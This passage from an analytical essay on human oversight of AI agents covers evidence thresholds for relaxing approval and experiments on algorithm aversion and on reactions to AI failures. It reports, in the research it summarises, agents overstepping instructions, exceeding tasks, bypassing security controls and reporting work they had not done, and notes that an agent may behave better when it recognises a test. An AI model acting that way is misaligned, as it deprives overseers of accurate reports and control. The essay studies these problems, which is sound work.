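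The argument from legitimacy hardly applies to a developer's private project, and it is weaker where the affected people would choose the more accurate process. A patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about who makes it. Advocates of human decisions therefore need to explain who would suffer from the extra errors and whether those people have had any say.

### How an agent might earn its autonomy

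Developers, academics and government researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 later proposed a compromise. The organisation using an agent would require human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is, and would relax those requirements as the agent proved reliable. The developer would supply performance data to support the change. The proposal is attractive because it ties the amount of human effort to evidence, but it sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

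A short clean record proves little about rare disasters. If an agent takes a dangerous action with probability p each time, the chance of n actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives p of roughly 3/n, the highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean actions are compatible with a rate of up to about one dangerous action in 333, or two a week at a hundred actions a day. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the principal would need about 300,000 clean actions. These figures assume that the actions are independent and that future work resembles past work.

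The record is also only as reliable as the reviewers who produced it. Suppose reviewers notice one dangerous action in seven, as in Anthropic's test, and nothing else reveals the damage. An agent that attempted seven dangerous actions would still have about one chance in three of a clean record. A principal who wants to relax human checks because of past approvals must therefore first establish that the checks worked. Carefully reviewing a random sample would help, as would planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Even a principal who intends to replace human oversight may therefore need to repair some of it first.

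Ordinary work contains few of the cases that matter most. Trębacz and colleagues found too few dangerous situations in OpenAI's internal traffic to test their reviewer, so they constructed more. When Anthropic evaluated auto mode, it had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping its instructions. An adequate record would combine months of normal use with deliberate tests, such as asking an agent to summarise a deleted file and seeing whether it admits that it can't. However, an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

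An AI system's reliability depends on its particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. A year of safe code editing doesn't show that an agent can handle payments safely, and it is at most partial evidence about a new model in the same product. Users may still carry trust over from one model to the next. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code lengthened smoothly across model releases rather than jumping at each launch. It suggests several causes, including users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. If trust explains much of the increase, users are extending to new models some of the confidence they gained with old ones.

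It makes sense to relax approval first for actions that people can reverse, because mistakes there do little harm and add to the evidence. For irreversible actions, waiting for failures is a bad way to learn, so the principal has to rely more on tests and fixed limits. Where people should decide for reasons of legitimacy rather than accuracy, no performance record is enough to justify removing them.

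Someone must also judge the record. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate choice by developers, which need not rise with an agent's capability. According to the blogger Changkun, the essay proposes "autonomy certificates" that would cap an agent's independence based on its abilities and where it works. A vendor that certified its own agent would have a conflict of interest, because it sells more when customers trust the agent with more. Mitchell and colleagues want to remove the same conflict from human review. An outside assessor would be better, provided the vendor disclosed the agent's failures as well as its successes.

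## When people prefer an algorithm to a human

A decision-maker who replaces a human checker with an automated one is relying on a machine's judgement over a person's. Psychologists long assumed that few people would do this willingly, but for decades the assumption rested on anecdotes that nobody had tested in an experiment. In the 1950s, for example, Paul Meehl reported that simple formulas predicted better than clinical experts, and the experts didn't believe it. Experiments have since produced mixed results. People who have not yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer it to another person, but their preference depends heavily on who the other person is and on whether they themselves keep some say in the result.

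### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, and could revise their guess. Some were told that an algorithm had calculated the estimate, and others were told it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

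Logg and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then moves to 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 sets of data, reports an average of 32 per cent for advisers whose description suggests low quality and 48 per cent for those whose description suggests high quality. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's seems to have had roughly the same effect as describing an adviser favourably.

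The same thing happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37 per cent against 21) and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (38 against 26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice by 14 points. The researchers may have been wrong partly because earlier work is often misread. The 2015 paper that introduced the term "algorithm aversion" found it only in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes.

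These participants were choosing how much to listen, and they still wrote the final answer themselves, so they remained in the loop. In another of the experiments, which comes closer to delegation, 403 people chose whose estimate should determine their bonus before they had seen the information needed to make an estimate. The task was to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers. The algorithm was the choice of 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and of 66 per cent when the alternative was their own.

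Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement. This matters for oversight because a developer who stopped approving an agent's commands would give up their own judgement, while a municipality that removed its caseworkers' oversight would give up someone else's. The algorithm did best when compared with someone else's judgement.

The 88 per cent needs some caution. Participants learned that the model was sophisticated and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, while the human alternative was an anonymous stranger with no training. People who favoured the algorithm also relied on it less than they should have. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314. Participants should have moved their own guesses halfway towards the single person's guess and all the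 way to the algorithm's average. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's guess and 34 per cent of the way towards the average.

### When the preference reverses

Researchers who pool many experiments need a common scale, since one study measures trust on a questionnaire and another measures choices about money. They generally use Cohen's d:

d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) ÷ standard deviation

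The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses vary. In the weight-guessing experiment, the two averages were 0.15 apart and the standard deviation was about 0.36, which gives a d of 0.42. A positive d means people favour the AI, and a negative d means they favour the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that a randomly chosen person judging the AI responds more favourably than a randomly chosen person judging the human about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if d were zero.

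Xin Qin and colleagues pooled 442 such effects from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether the task calls for treating somebody as an individual. People favour AI where it seems more capable and individual treatment seems unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), and favour the human everywhere else (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, the AI gets the better response about 58 per cent of the time in the first case, and the human about 64 per cent of the time in the second.

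MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the research, contrasts stock forecasts, which people readily take from AI, with skin cancer diagnosis. Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies the cancer more accurately, because they feel that a doctor will understand their circumstances. The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper supports this explanation. With eight outliers removed, people preferred humans (d = −0.43) for tasks where AI seemed capable but they wanted individual treatment, so AI's perceived ability did not make up for its impersonality. A simpler theory, that people trust machines with analytical work and humans with emotional work, failed to predict when people would favour AI.

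If Qin and colleagues are right, people should be much more willing to automate the check on a coding agent than the check on a benefits decision, because a claimant may have many personal circumstances to consider and a shell command has none. Their theory also concerns how capable AI *seems*, so a principal could lose interest in human reviewers because automated ones have improved or because a vendor has described them persuasively.

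A second synthesis finds a mild preference for humans overall. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. The average conceals enormous variation. According to the detailed results that Zehnle and colleagues posted online, a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78. The breakdown by circumstance is more informative:

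| Circumstance | Average d | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05* | 86 |
| The alternative is a human expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| The alternative is a non-expert | 0.01* | 83 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 | 28 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 | 102 |
| AI performs better | −0.11* | 35 |
| Operations and management | −0.12* | 167 |
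| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The rows on autonomy are the most relevant to oversight. People hardly mind AI that has little freedom to act, but mind it more when it decides for itself. The rows on expertise help to explain why Logg and colleagues found so much appreciation for algorithms, since the human alternative in their studies was usually an ordinary member of the public. People would probably be more willing to choose a trained reviewer over an algorithm than they were to choose a stranger. The low figures for welfare and law are consistent with Qin and colleagues' point about individual treatment, although the welfare figure rests on only 15 effects.

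Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has also shrunk, from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence changed most, from −0.51 before 2010 to about zero, while feelings about AI (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) remained slightly negative. People may now accept that AI is good at a task but still be a little reluctant to use it.

The newest study in that synthesis dates from 2023, before coding agents came into wide use, and the trend is hard to extrapolate. More capable systems should meet less resistance, but agents also have the extensive autonomy that people dislike. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also find a small and decreasing reluctance across 287 effects and more than 119,000 people. They argue that people judge a tool by its costs and benefits but respond to an agent more as they would to another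 person. They cite research in which people who saw AI as an agent worried more about betrayal and held it to a higher standard of trust. Reluctance may therefore fall for AI that advises but persist, or even grow, for AI that acts.

Zehnle and colleagues suggest that aversion results partly from how researchers study it, because effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their detailed results support this only modestly. The average effect was −0.16 when participants had money at stake and −0.22 when they didn't. It was −0.14 in studies of actual behaviour and −0.23 in the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. Aversion was, if anything, slightly larger in field settings, though only 21 of the 440 effects came from the field.

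Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people rate AI and human advice about equally when they only evaluate it, but prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it. For example, they rate a health plan written by AI as highly as a human's when they don't have to follow it, but are more likely to adopt the human's plan. This preference weakens when the decision feels remote from the person's own life. That may be why Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm even though they had to act on its advice and could win money, since little in their own lives depended on a stranger's weight or next week's song charts.

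An average near zero can also mean that people disagree. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about evenly divided in simple choices between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference. If principals are similarly divided, some may drop human checks that others would keep.

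### The wish to keep some say

Many people who refuse to hand a decision over completely will hand over most of it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how well real American school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants were given nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model based on the same facts. They learned that the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

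Some 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. Dietvorst and colleagues then varied the size of the permitted adjustment in a second study, with 816 people recruited online. In that study, 47 per cent chose the model when they could make no adjustment, 68 per cent when they could adjust by up to two points, and 71 per cent when the limit was either five or ten. Two points is a tiny allowance on a hundred-point scale, and people who had it used only 1.3 points on average.

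People want control over other people's forecasts as well as a model's. In a supplementary study of 2,014 people, letting participants adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the model's from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another participant's from 21 to 41 per cent. People apparently want a say over any source they expect to be wrong sometimes.

This finding weakens the hope that the desire for control will preserve human oversight, because a principal may feel as reassured by a nominal power to intervene as by a real one. Limits on adjustment can also conflict with the purpose of a check. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to make adjustments of up to ten points had an average error of 17.9 points, against 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely, so the limit seems to have protected them from their own bad corrections. The limit did little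 harm in that task, but a doctor who could change a program's recommendations only slightly could not rule out a transfusion for a patient who refuses blood.

The third study also suggests that having control can make people more willing to give it up. Participants first made ten forecasts, either with or without the power to adjust the model, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent now chose to use it alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. This may instead be because the people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own, so they never found out how badly they would have done. Still, the result fits the energy practitioner's plan to start with humans in the loop and release them gradually, and it suggests that early human involvement may build the confidence that leads people to end that involvement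 later.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same forecasting task to examine what happens to accuracy. They offered 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, a choice between a model's estimates and another person's. The two sources gave almost identical estimates for every school student, and participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood, and seven percentage points more often when they could change it as much as they liked.

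The changes made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 points to 18.0. The human monitors changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them all. But they were a little less likely to intervene when an estimate was badly wrong (60 per cent of the time) than when it was closer to the truth (64 per cent), and they made smaller corrections to the bad ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed to act as an emergency brake.

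However, the monitors had an almost impossible task because they saw only facts that the model had already used. Those facts did not distinguish a student who did unexpectedly well in the test from others with the same background. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant is in a much better position. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a person who has no extra information, but weak evidence about a person who has some. A broader synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), found that combinations of people and AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, though the results vary by task.

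People will also give up control for a good enough outcome. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial or romantic matters. The options differed in how much control they left to the participant and how good the outcome would be. Participants cared about both, though the relative importance of each depended on the context, and they showed little dislike of algorithms as such. If people generally choose this way, more of them will be tempted to give up control as AI improves, even if they value control as much as ever.

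### Do managers and officials choose in the same way?

Most of the people in these experiments were consumers, students or online workers who made decisions for themselves in tasks that had no consequences for an organisation, so they were not principals in any practical sense. The articles that Qin and colleagues analysed are largely about customers, job applicants, patients, passengers and news readers. One is about public employees, but it examines how fair they find their managers' use of algorithms. These syntheses contain few studies of managers, officials or investors who decide how other people's work should be done. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* reasonably concludes that the best-known experiments do not justify a general claim that executives either defer to AI or reject it.

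Participants in the experiments also face a different choice from a principal deciding about oversight. They choose who produces an estimate, while the principal has already given the work to a machine and must decide whether a person should check it. Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly chose the algorithm, but they also said that a human should monitor algorithms used for important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75, and more than 30 per cent answered 100. However, these answers had no consequences for them, and in another study, which Schaap and colleagues cite, people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether they used it.

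Li and colleagues' synthesis has a similar gap. They define acceptance as a favourable attitude to AI or the decision to start using it, before its use becomes routine. A principal usually removes a check once the system is already in use.

Principals may well be less averse to algorithms than consumers are. A manager at a benefits agency makes decisions that mostly affect strangers, and people are more open to AI advice when a decision feels distant. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays a suggestion that this explains much of the disagreement in the field, because people tend to favour algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. Nobody has yet tested this explanation properly. If it is right, surveys of the public will overstate how strongly institutions want to keep human judgement, particularly in welfare and law, where the public's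 preference for humans is among the strongest.

Cost probably also favours the algorithm. The human estimates in these experiments were free, while an organisation has to pay its reviewers and wait for them. It might therefore choose the algorithm even if it mildly prefers human judgement. However, a manager may have to explain a bad decision to a court or a board, and few of the experiments include that kind of accountability.

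Professional experience may make people harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 members of the public. One task was to forecast whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the EU by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, as in the other experiments. The professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, they made less accurate forecasts than the public did.

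The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. The more interesting result is that these professionals preferred their own judgment to advice and did not favor human advisers over the algorithm. If executives are like them, they may insist on keeping their own final say but care little whether their subordinates keep theirs.

Older surveys also found professionals reluctant to use algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which many of 149 professional forecasters ignored statistical methods or gave them too little weight, and a 2009 survey in which only 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make predictions. Both surveys covered statistical tools that predate current AI, and people may have avoided those tools for reasons such as cost or unfamiliarity. The AI Futures Project describes chatbots spreading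 rapidly among doctors and lawyers, which suggests that these surveys are now a poor guide.

Once an organisation has adopted a system, its officials may follow it closely. Catalonia uses a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and an official confirms or changes each assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, officials agree with the program 96.8 per cent of the time. But because their job is to check its assessments, their agreement is weak evidence of what the prison authorities would prefer. A study of delegated investing, cited by Sele and Chugunova, found no aversion to algorithms even when people handed over the whole decision.

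On balance, the evidence suggests that a general dislike of machines won't keep people in the loop. Before people have seen a machine fail, that dislike is small and has been shrinking, and a token power to intervene removes much of it. It may last longer where people want individual treatment, as in welfare and criminal justice, provided that they can influence the principal. These findings don't confirm that competition will remove human checks, because nobody in the experiments had to pay for a check or lost business by keeping one. Researchers could test this by asking managers to spend their own department's budget on reviewers for a real process. They would tell the managers how many errors human reviewers and an automated check each catch, then vary the cost of the human reviewers. Managers who kept paying for human reviewers who caught no more errors than the automated check would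 be showing a preference for human oversight that the existing experiments cannot measure.

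## How people react when they see an AI system fail

Most people in the experiments described so far had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Anyone who uses an AI system for long will see several, and a common claim is that users then overcorrect, meaning that their reliance changes more than the failure justifies. If they do, we would expect failures to bring back human checks, at least for a while. Showing that people rely less on a system after it fails doesn't establish that they overcorrect, because relying less is often sensible.

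### How much one failure should change

Suppose two users of a coding agent both expect it to fail on 2 per cent of tasks. One has worked with similar agents for months, and the expectation rests on evidence worth 200 tasks. The other is going by a colleague's recommendation and a few trials, worth 10 tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compare people's reactions with a standard statistical model that treats an expectation as a record of imagined past tasks and adds the real ones to it:

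new expected failure rate = (imagined failures + new failures) ÷ (imagined tasks + new tasks)

The first user starts with 4 imagined failures in 200 tasks, and the second with 0.2 in 10. Each then sees one failure in the next ten tasks. The first user should now expect a failure rate of 5 ÷ 210, or about 2.4 per cent, and the second 1.2 ÷ 20, or 6 per cent.

Whether they should check the system's work depends on how much time checking takes and how much it saves. Suppose an undetected failure wastes an hour of either user's time, while checking a task takes two minutes and always reveals a failure. Checking is then worthwhile when the failure rate is above 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3 per cent. Neither user had reason to check before the failure. Afterwards, the second user should start checking every task and the first should carry on as before. If both start checking, only the first has overcorrected,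 although an observer would see the same reaction from both.

The formula includes how often failures happen but not how large they are. A user who expected to lose an hour at worst, and then watches the agent delete a week's work, also learns how bad a failure can be. If it turns out that the average failure wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.33 per cent, and both users should do it. To show that people overcorrect, an experimenter therefore needs to know what they expected, how firmly they expected it and what they had at stake, but few experiments measure all three.

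### The experiments behind "algorithm aversion"

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business degree. They used application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict real students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

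Some participants first watched fifteen of the model's forecasts, each followed by the student's true result. Others made fifteen forecasts themselves and learned the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

Another of the experiments, with 1,036 people online, used the task of ranking American states by departing airline passengers. Participants saw or made ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single one. Two later re-analyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who made each choice:

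| What participants saw before betting | Bet on the model, student task | Bet on the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Overall, 64 per cent of those who had not seen the model at work bet on it in the student task, compared with 24 per cent of those who had. In the airline task, the shares were 57 and 43 per cent. Seeing their own mistakes made no significant difference to people's choices in either task, although the model was more accurate in both. Its average error was 23 percentiles in the student task, compared with 27 for people, and about 4 ranks in the airline task, compared with 8 for people. Participants who had seen the model at work were also less likely to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

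These results show that people often abandon a better forecaster after seeing it make mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how people react to a brief failure, because participants in the student task saw fifteen forecasts, most of them far from correct. If students were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by 25 percentile points on average. The model was hardly better than that, so it was reasonable to lose confidence in it.

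Seeing the model's forecasts moved people's stated beliefs about its accuracy closer to the truth. Participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 47 per cent of the time, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts thought 28 per cent. Its actual rate, judging by what its forecasts would have earned, was about 18 per cent, so both groups overestimated it. Participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own overestimated themselves by more, putting their own success rate at 32 per cent when participants' actual rate was about 14 per cent.

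On average, this last group still believed that the model was right more often than they were, but 77 per cent of them bet on themselves. Participants gave these estimates after betting, so the figures may not reflect what they thought when they bet. However, in all five experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People erred more by requiring the model to be better than a human by too wide a margin than by misjudging how well it performed.

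One explanation is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes, and Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn. Pointing out that an algorithm does learn could reduce this avoidance. The expectation that humans would improve seems to have been wrong in the student task, where people were off by about 27 percentiles in both the practice and paid rounds.

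Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a different explanation that Dietvorst later proposed with Soaham Bharti. They suggested that people tolerate the greater variation in human forecasts because they want the chance of an exceptionally good one. The 2015 results don't easily fit this explanation, because participants in every group in the airline task thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

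### Mistakes that no person would make

Users may react to the kind of mistakes an AI system makes as well as the number. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, and so infer too much from its failures at tasks that humans find easy.

When a person fails an easy question, it is stronger evidence of low ability than when they fail a hard one. Suppose strong students fail an easy question 2 per cent of the time and weak students 30 per cent. One failure then multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 15. If strong students fail a hard question 60 per cent of the time and weak students 90 per cent, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. But an AI system's failures may have little to do with what humans find hard. If so, the two failures are equally strong evidence about the system, and a user who gives the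 easy one ten times the weight will misjudge it.

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems to test how people react when an AI system fails. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, solved 82 per cent of the problems, and the average person solved 67 per cent. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

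A field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents produced the same reaction outside mathematics. The parents read real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot, had misunderstood the question. Every answer was useless, but some were much stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advising where to install it is a more understandable mistake than recommending baby food. The strange errors lowered parents' expectations by 80 per cent more than the understandable ones did. Thirty-nine per cent of parents who had seen strange errors then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Few in either group went on to use it (1.3 and 3.3 per cent).

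The same habit of mind can also make people trust a system too much. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People were better at the easy problems (78 per cent against the AI's 66) and the AI was better at the hard ones (66 per cent against 23), so the best policy was to use both. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a neutral "black box". A principal impressed by an agent's success at difficult work might remove people from easier work that they still do better than the agent.

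*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, examines mistakes that even a person with little expertise can confidently recognise. These mistakes put people off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, both in an experiment where people estimated quantities with a predictive model and in one where they used a large language model for reasoning. A further experiment, repeating an influential earlier study, suggested that blatant mistakes explain some of the aversion found there too.

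In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result but mostly did not find it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Because a higher bid could cost them money, the bids measured how willing they were to rely on the tool.

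More errors reduced the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But errors on easy diagrams did more to lower the general expectations of AI that people reported in a questionnaire. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard ones.

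The results are compatible if errors on easy tasks change what people think of a system more than how much they will pay to use it. The errors may also have differed in how foolish they looked. Recommending baby food in reply to a question about car seats is absurd, while a faulty diagram with three boxes may just look wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can live with an odd pattern of failures once they understand it, as they do with calculators, which excel at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. If so, the penalty for strange errors should shrink as users gain experience, which would help explain why it appeared mainly among people with little exposure to AI.

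### Signs that people react too little

Biswas and colleagues measured directly whether people change their expectations by the right amount. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. At the start of each task, participants said how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate of the chance that the assistant would be right next time. The researchers used these responses to express the strength of each person's initial expectation as a number of imagined trials. After every real trial, participants saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate.

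On average, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes (52 per cent in the main analysis). If the second coding-agent user did the same, the failure would raise that user's expected rate from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent instead of 6.

The estimate combines reactions to successes and failures, so it doesn't rule out a stronger reaction to failures. It also depends on how accurately people could say in advance how firm their views were, and random errors in those answers would make them look slower to learn than they were. Even so, people changed their views by only half as much as was warranted on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overcorrect.

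People carried their impressions from one task to another. A rating ten points higher at the end of one task raised the starting rating in the next by about three points. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since a system that is bad at grammar may also be badly made in other respects. But the carry-over means that a failure at one task can reduce reliance on a system for work that it does well.

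Participants in the diagram experiment also seem to have reacted mildly to errors. Dividing their bids by the 50-cent reward gives an implied chance of success of 54 per cent after one error in ten tasks and 42 per cent after five. The implied chance of success fell by only 12 points, although the observed failure rate rose by 40. By the formula, that is the right reaction for someone whose prior expectation carried as much weight as about 23 observed tasks. That is a rather firm expectation about a tool that no participant had used. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill.

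People may also not react to a failure because they don't recognise it. In four experiments on conversations with AI advisers, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, a model whose earlier answers had all been wrong persuaded them as well as one whose answers had all been correct. Some failures are easy for users to notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but a caseworker may never learn that a program undervalued a claim.

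The closest evidence on AI agents comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 73 people who frequently delegate work to agents. The survey covered 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, exceeding the task or reporting work the agent had not done. Each participant read realistic descriptions of five of these and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and how likely they were to delegate again.

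People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than people who only imagined it. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.87 points when those imagining the failure thought it plausible, and 0.98 when they thought it implausible. People who had experienced the failures also considered them less serious. Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

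The study suggests that surveys about hypothetical failures will exaggerate how regular users react to real ones. It doesn't show that failures increase trust. It recruited people who were still using agents often, so anyone who had given up after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. The failures participants had experienced may also have been milder than the ones others imagined.

The participants' longer-term remedies are more informative about oversight. The most common was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the remedies from people who had experienced the failure. Others restricted what the agent could do without being asked, or began to check its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had done more than its task required, discarded the changes and redid the work. This person then stopped relying on the agent's summary and reviewed every change before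 accepting it, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. An experiment in which people can only choose between a human and a machine cannot record this kind of reaction.

Participants were significantly less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control than after other failures, averaging 2.1 out of 5. They also thought that the most serious kinds of failure were generally the hardest to notice. If they are right, users are most likely to miss the failures that would be most likely to make them restore a check.

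### When the human makes the mistake

People can also turn to an algorithm after seeing a human fail. In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder gave 302 people a story in which a human, an algorithm or neither made an error and then corrected it. When neither had made an error, 28 per cent chose the algorithm for the next task. The share was 56 per cent when the human had made and corrected an error, and 33 per cent when the algorithm had, which is not significantly different from 28 per cent.

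The story always included a correction, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a human error on its own. The correction seems to matter a great deal for algorithms. In another study, 476 people predicted strangers' incomes for money. They avoided the algorithm after seeing that it and they had both made mistakes, but trusted it again when both could learn from those mistakes. Reich and colleagues also found that people avoid algorithms they believe cannot learn.

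In the two experiments where Müller-Trede and colleagues compared reactions to people and algorithms, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had. The participants in the 2015 experiments were more forgiving of human error, but most of them were judging their own forecasts. When participants judged a stranger's forecasts instead, seeing the errors lowered their confidence, though not enough to change their bets significantly. A manager who sees a reviewer approve an obviously dangerous command is judging somebody else, and may quickly conclude that a machine should do the reviewing.

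Custom may protect the human's role in some jobs. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, 2025) found, in two studies with 1,199 people, that participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than a human's when they had learned that humans conventionally made the decision. That condition fits decisions about benefit claims and criminal sentences better than the review of an AI agent's shell commands, which vendors have already begun to automate.

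### Whether trust comes back

A failure rate of 2 per cent means one failure in 50 tasks. Both users in the earlier example saw one failure in ten tasks, so both need 40 more without a failure before their expected rate returns to 2 per cent. The less experienced user's estimate rises much further at first but also falls faster. Reduced reliance that was reasonable on the day of the failure therefore becomes excessive if it continues unchanged through a long run of successes.

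Research on automation gives mixed evidence on whether people regain trust after a failure. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, cite an older study in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. They also cite robot studies with conflicting results on when a failure damages trust most. In one, it was at the end of a task, and in another, a severe failure at the beginning did the most damage.

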